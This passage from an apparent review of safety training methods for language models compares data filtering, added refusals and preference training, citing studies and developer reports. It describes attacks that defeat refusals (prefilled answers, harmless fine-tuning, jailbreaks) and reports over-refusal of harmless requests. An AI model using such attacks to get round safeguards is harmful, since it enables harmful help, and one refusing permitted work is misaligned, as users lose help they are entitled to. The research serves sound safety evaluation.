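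In a footnote, the team reports that it also tried fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual form of RLHF, but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The footnote gives no figures, and a 124-million-parameter model from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the result is a reminder that reinforcement learning is harder to get right than supervised fine-tuning, and that its theoretical advantage doesn't guarantee a better model.

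In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues tested the limits of deletion in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial medical world of invented drugs and their effects. Asking which drug would cause heart failure counts as harmful, but asking what a drug does counts as safe, even if the effect is heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. The team pretrained models with 135 million parameters on differently treated versions of the same data, then taught all of them to refuse harmful questions.

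All the models refused direct harmful requests, so the team tested them with two attacks. One supplied the beginning of the model's answer, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmless data before making the request. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment of the pretraining data | Started answer | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete statements of which drug causes a harmful effect | 30.6% | 43.2% |
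| Rewrite those statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete everything that mentions a harmful effect | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Delete as in the first row and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deleting only the harmful statements wasn't enough to stop the attacks, because a model that had learned that a drug causes heart failure could work out the answer when asked which drug causes heart failure. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect stopped the attacks but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%.

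The team's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a safety verdict after each short passage. The model learns to write these verdicts in its own answers and to stop after an unsafe one. The method resembles conditional training, but places the marker after the text instead of before it. The model gained most of the protection of strict filtering without the loss of knowledge, and its accuracy on safe questions was 75.00%.

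The large drop in accuracy with strict filtering may not carry over to fine-tuning. These models learned everything they knew from the filtered data, while a model being fine-tuned already has most of its knowledge from pretraining. Useful and dangerous knowledge also overlap unusually closely in the artificial world. A developer who filters medical or security data could still face a milder version of the same trade-off, since harmful and good answers often depend on the same facts.

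## Choosing a method, combining them and checking the result

Without a direct comparison of the two methods, a developer has to choose between them using indirect evidence. In the four cases below, the choice depends mostly on what the model can already do and what is wrong with the data.

### An aligned model, a small contaminated dataset and no label budget

If a developer has an aligned model and 3,000 chat samples, about 3% of them harmful, filtering is the better choice. Preference training leaves the harmful samples in the SFT data, so the developer would damage the model and then have to repair it.

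A current safety classifier or an LLM judge is good enough for a first pass if it reads the responses as well as the prompts. At $0.001 per sample, a judge costs $3. With the 6% error rate assumed earlier, it would flag about 260 samples. One person could read them all in about half a day and put the good ones back.

A developer without that half-day could have the original model answer the flagged prompts again and train on the new answers. An aligned model should refuse most of the harmful prompts and answer most of the harmless ones, so a harmless prompt flagged by mistake would usually lose only its stored answer. None of the papers discussed here tests this exact method, but two findings support it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the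 datasets' answers and once with the model's own. Training on the model's own answers damaged its safety far less. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in DPO, where the model began to refuse too much and forgot other skills when people had written the chosen refusals, but not when it had written them itself.

If the model trained on filtered data is still clearly more harmful than the original, the developer should reconsider filtering, because the remaining damage may come from samples that look harmless. It is also worth reading a hundred unflagged samples. If several are harmful, the filter needs a different judge. If most of the dataset is harmful, deletion leaves too little to train on, and KTO becomes more attractive because it also learns from bad samples.

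### An aligned model and a large dataset that looks clean

Here the developer should start with a trial run on all the data, because harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets. After training on school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to the test prompts rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. For Qwen 3 4B the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, and a developer who got that result would have no safety reason to filter the data.

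If the trial run shows damage, adding refusals is usually easier than deleting data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca samples plus a small number of safety samples. They compared safety samples picked at random with refusals of harmful requests picked evenly across categories of harm. A reward model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

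| Safety samples added | Random | Refusals, spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The best selection method for 100 samples, which picked refusals similar to known examples of each kind of harm, reached 1.39, 41% below the score with no safety samples. The paper's abstract gives the added data as 0.05% of the total, but 100 out of 20,000 is 0.5%. Careful selection matters most when there are few samples. With 500, random ones work almost as well, so a developer could skip the selection. Rewriting about 3,000 harmful answers as refusals with GPT-4o mini cost roughly $0.70.

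The drawback is over-refusal, which rose as Pham and colleagues added samples. If the model already refuses too many harmless requests, a gradient filter may be the better first step, since SafeTulu hardly changed over-refusal. Filtering also makes sense if several hundred refusals don't restore the model's original safety. It is less promising for a specialised dataset, where LARF did little better than random deletion.

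### A base model with no safe behaviour yet

Filtering can't supply good answers a base model lacks, so the developer has to start with examples of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a model trained on SFT data with about 5% refusals answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

The other 95% of the data also matters. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. After the team mixed in helpful answers, the best versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14.0–22.6% of harmless ones. The best mixture differed between models.

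Refusing one harmless prompt in five or six is still a lot, which is a good reason to continue with preference training. A preference pair can mark a needless refusal as the rejected response, which SFT cannot do. NVIDIA built such pairs for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), along with pairs that rank a safe answer to a harmful prompt above an unsafe one.

Preference training works poorly as the first step because a base model almost never refuses, so a judge rarely has a refusal to compare with a harmful answer. After SFT, the model may refuse so consistently that harmful answers are missing instead. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tried to build DPO pairs from the model's own responses, but most harmful prompts yielded no pairs because the fine-tuned model never complied with them. The paper did not take harmful answers from another model, whereas NVIDIA collected responses from five open models,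 some of them prompted with jailbreaks, and used classifiers to find the unsafe ones.

If the SFT model already refuses new harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, a preference stage adds little safety. If the model fails on jailbreaks or borderline requests, that is a reason to add one, because the model still gives both good and bad answers to those prompts.

### A domain where people disagree about harm

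A filter would apply one definition of harm to all jokes about gender, for example, and the developer might never see which opinions it had deleted. A better plan is to filter only what almost everyone rejects and collect preference labels for the rest, keeping each labeller's vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing labellers who reflect the people the model will serve. It compares the task to that of a court, which decides by majority but records the dissenting opinions.

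In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Ratings of the same response differed about 85% of the time, counting neighbouring points on a five-point scale as different. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did.

The team then trained models with DPO on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and using only responses on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039. These results seem to favor keeping disagreement in the data, but some of the advantage may come from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and if raters agreed fully on about 15% of those responses, the model trained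 only on unanimous ratings had about 260 responses to learn from. Keeping every rating still produces a single model, so the developer has to decide whose view prevails when ratings conflict.

Evidence about why people disagree would change the plan. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that with three labellers, a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. More labellers and some repeated items would help distinguish the two. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the developer needs clearer instructions, and a majority vote is then reasonable. If the split follows groups of users, more votes won't settle it. If most people accept a detailed written definition, a filter based on it may be enough.

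### Combining the methods

A developer who can afford both methods can use them in this order:

1. Filter the fine-tuning data and add a few hundred refusals.
2. Run SFT on the result.
3. Have the new model answer prompts, and label pairs of answers, mostly by machine.
4. Remove bad preference pairs.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with DPO or RLHF.

Filtering comes first because SFT strongly trains the model towards any harmful answer left in the data, and because the SFT model generates the responses for the third step.

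One way to combine AI and human labels is to send people only the hard pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on the labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. They kept GPT-4o's label where the two strongly agreed and automatically reversed it where they strongly disagreed. People labeled the doubtful pairs ranked next to the reversed ones. The team then trained a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out other doubtful pairs, and repeated the process.

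With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's agreement with people's choices on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, 7% was enough to raise it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team also trained models with DPO on four versions of the HH-RLHF labels and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to those of the SFT model:

| Labels | Win rate |
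|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling the hard pairs | 58.1% |
| People only | 55.7% |

The third version beat full human labelling, probably because the procedure also discards or corrects noisy labels. At $1 per pair, labelling 6% of 10,000 pairs would cost $600 instead of $10,000. But the method can only reproduce the labels people would have given. In HH-RLHF, annotators often rejected a safe answer, so a model with a higher win rate isn't necessarily safer.

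In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with about 102,000 safety pairs and a reward model trained on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, and kept 32 features related to safety. They used these features to score how much safer the chosen response in each pair looked than the rejected one. They then deleted the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models, and tested whether these ranked safe responses above unsafe ones.

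| Pairs removed | 1B model, SAFER | 1B model, random | 3B model, SAFER | 3B model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 95.41 | 94.59 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 92.97 | 96.46 | 94.32 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 95.56 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 95.95 | 94.73 |
| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 95.76 | 94.05 |

Removing 4% of the pairs worked best. Shi and colleagues think that larger cuts also remove rare borderline pairs that the reward model needs. But the differences beyond 2% are small, and another table in the paper lists slightly lower scores for the 8% setting, so 4% may have come out best by chance. The comparison with random removal is more convincing because SAFER did better at every level for both models.

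These scores are for reward models that nobody used to train a chatbot. *When Do Model Internals Help?* fills part of that gap. It found that DPO on filtered PKU-SafeRLHF pairs made a small Qwen model safer than DPO on the original pairs. The best amount to remove will vary with the dataset. Kumar and colleagues, who used a stricter standard, discarded most of the pairs they checked.

### What developers do

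Developers who publish their methods use both filtering and preference training. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta relied more on preference training than most later developers have. Annotators wrote a few thousand safe answers for supervised fine-tuning, and Meta then switched entirely to RLHF for safety because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

To test how much safety data the model needed, Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and increased the safety samples in steps from none to about 0.1 million. Very unsafe answers became rarer and average helpfulness stayed the same, as measured by Meta's own reward models. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused a far larger share of 210 harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one about a recipe called "Christmas Crack". Meta also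 used preference labels for filtering. It had the model answer adversarial prompts again with a safety instruction, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a current version of the whole sequence. Reflection filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. For safety SFT, a model given the written safety policy produced several answers to each request, and an LLM judge discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Safety samples made up 1.6% of the SFT data for a separate "teacher" model, whose behaviour Beam was later trained to reproduce.

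Reflection then trained the safety teacher with reinforcement learning, using about five harmful tasks for every harmless one. An LLM judge rewarded the teacher for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reflection dropped the tasks that the SFT model already handled reliably. In relative terms, this stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the safety teacher with a second teacher trained for capability then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than after SFT and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. In Reflection's test, Beam declines 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

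For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA also produced safety answers according to a written policy, then removed any that a content-moderation classifier flagged. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained an "alignment teacher" mainly with RLHF and collected new preference data for it, to make the model better at chat. NVIDIA and Reflection now rely on written policies and automatic judges for much of their safety training, and at NVIDIA human preferences seem to matter most for the general quality of answers. Reflection's safety reward is a judge's verdict on a single answer, so it needs no preference pairs.

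### Checks after training

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness before and after fine-tuning | The filtered model is safer than the unfiltered one but less safe than the original |
| Random removal of the same number of samples | The benefit came from training on less data |
| Over-refusal | The model looks safe because it refuses almost everything |
| Task performance | The filter deleted samples that the task needed |
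| A second judge, not used for filtering | The filter and the test overlook the same kinds of harm |
| Several random seeds | One lucky run looks like an improvement |
| A retest after later fine-tuning | The model has lost its safety since the last test |

A before-and-after comparison should use more than one set of harmful prompts, because different sets can give opposite results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on maths problems, was much safer than the original model on one set and less safe on another.

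XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 450 prompts, of which only 250 are safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts refusals of those 250 alone, because refusing the other 200 is correct. It also tests its model on 1,539 harmful prompts and 1,539 closely related harmless ones, and reports the two refusal rates separately. A single average could hide the fact that a model refuses both kinds.

Task performance can fall when safety improves. SafeLoRA is a defence that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning instead of filtering the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model trained on science questions. It lowered the model's harmfulness from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on those questions fell from 55.4% to 46.3%.

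Good accuracy on the training task doesn't guarantee sensible answers elsewhere. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen 3 4B answered them well but also began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled 48.7% of its answers harmful, up from 27.0% before training, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety. Reading twenty of the answers would also have revealed the problem.

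A **second judge** matters most when the classifier scoring the model's answers also helped choose its training data. If that classifier misses financial fraud, the model learns from harmful samples about fraud left in the data, and the classifier then marks the model's answers about fraud as safe. *Safety for Whom?* used WildGuard in building its training data and scored the same test answers with both WildGuard and Llama Guard. Two judges can also disagree because they measure different things. For one small Llama model, harmful content fell during training while compliance with harmful requests rose.

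The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training samples, can change the result more than many filters do. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five seeds. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A developer who trained once with a filter and once without could therefore see a nine-point improvement even if the filter did nothing. Training with three seeds on each of the full, filtered and randomly reduced datasets would take nine runs, which is affordable for a small model but not for a large one.

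A model needs to be retested after further fine-tuning, even when the new data is harmless. *When Do Model Internals Help?* trained three models with DPO, after which one kind of jailbreak succeeded 2.7% of the time on average. After further fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca, it succeeded 43.6% of the time, which was still below the 73.5% for models that had skipped DPO. Over-refusal fell from 27.7% to 17.5% over the same period, so a developer who measured only over-refusal would have thought the models had improved. If retraining is too expensive, the developer can block harmful answers as they appear. For one of the three models, a detector that uses the model's activations lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in over-refusal.
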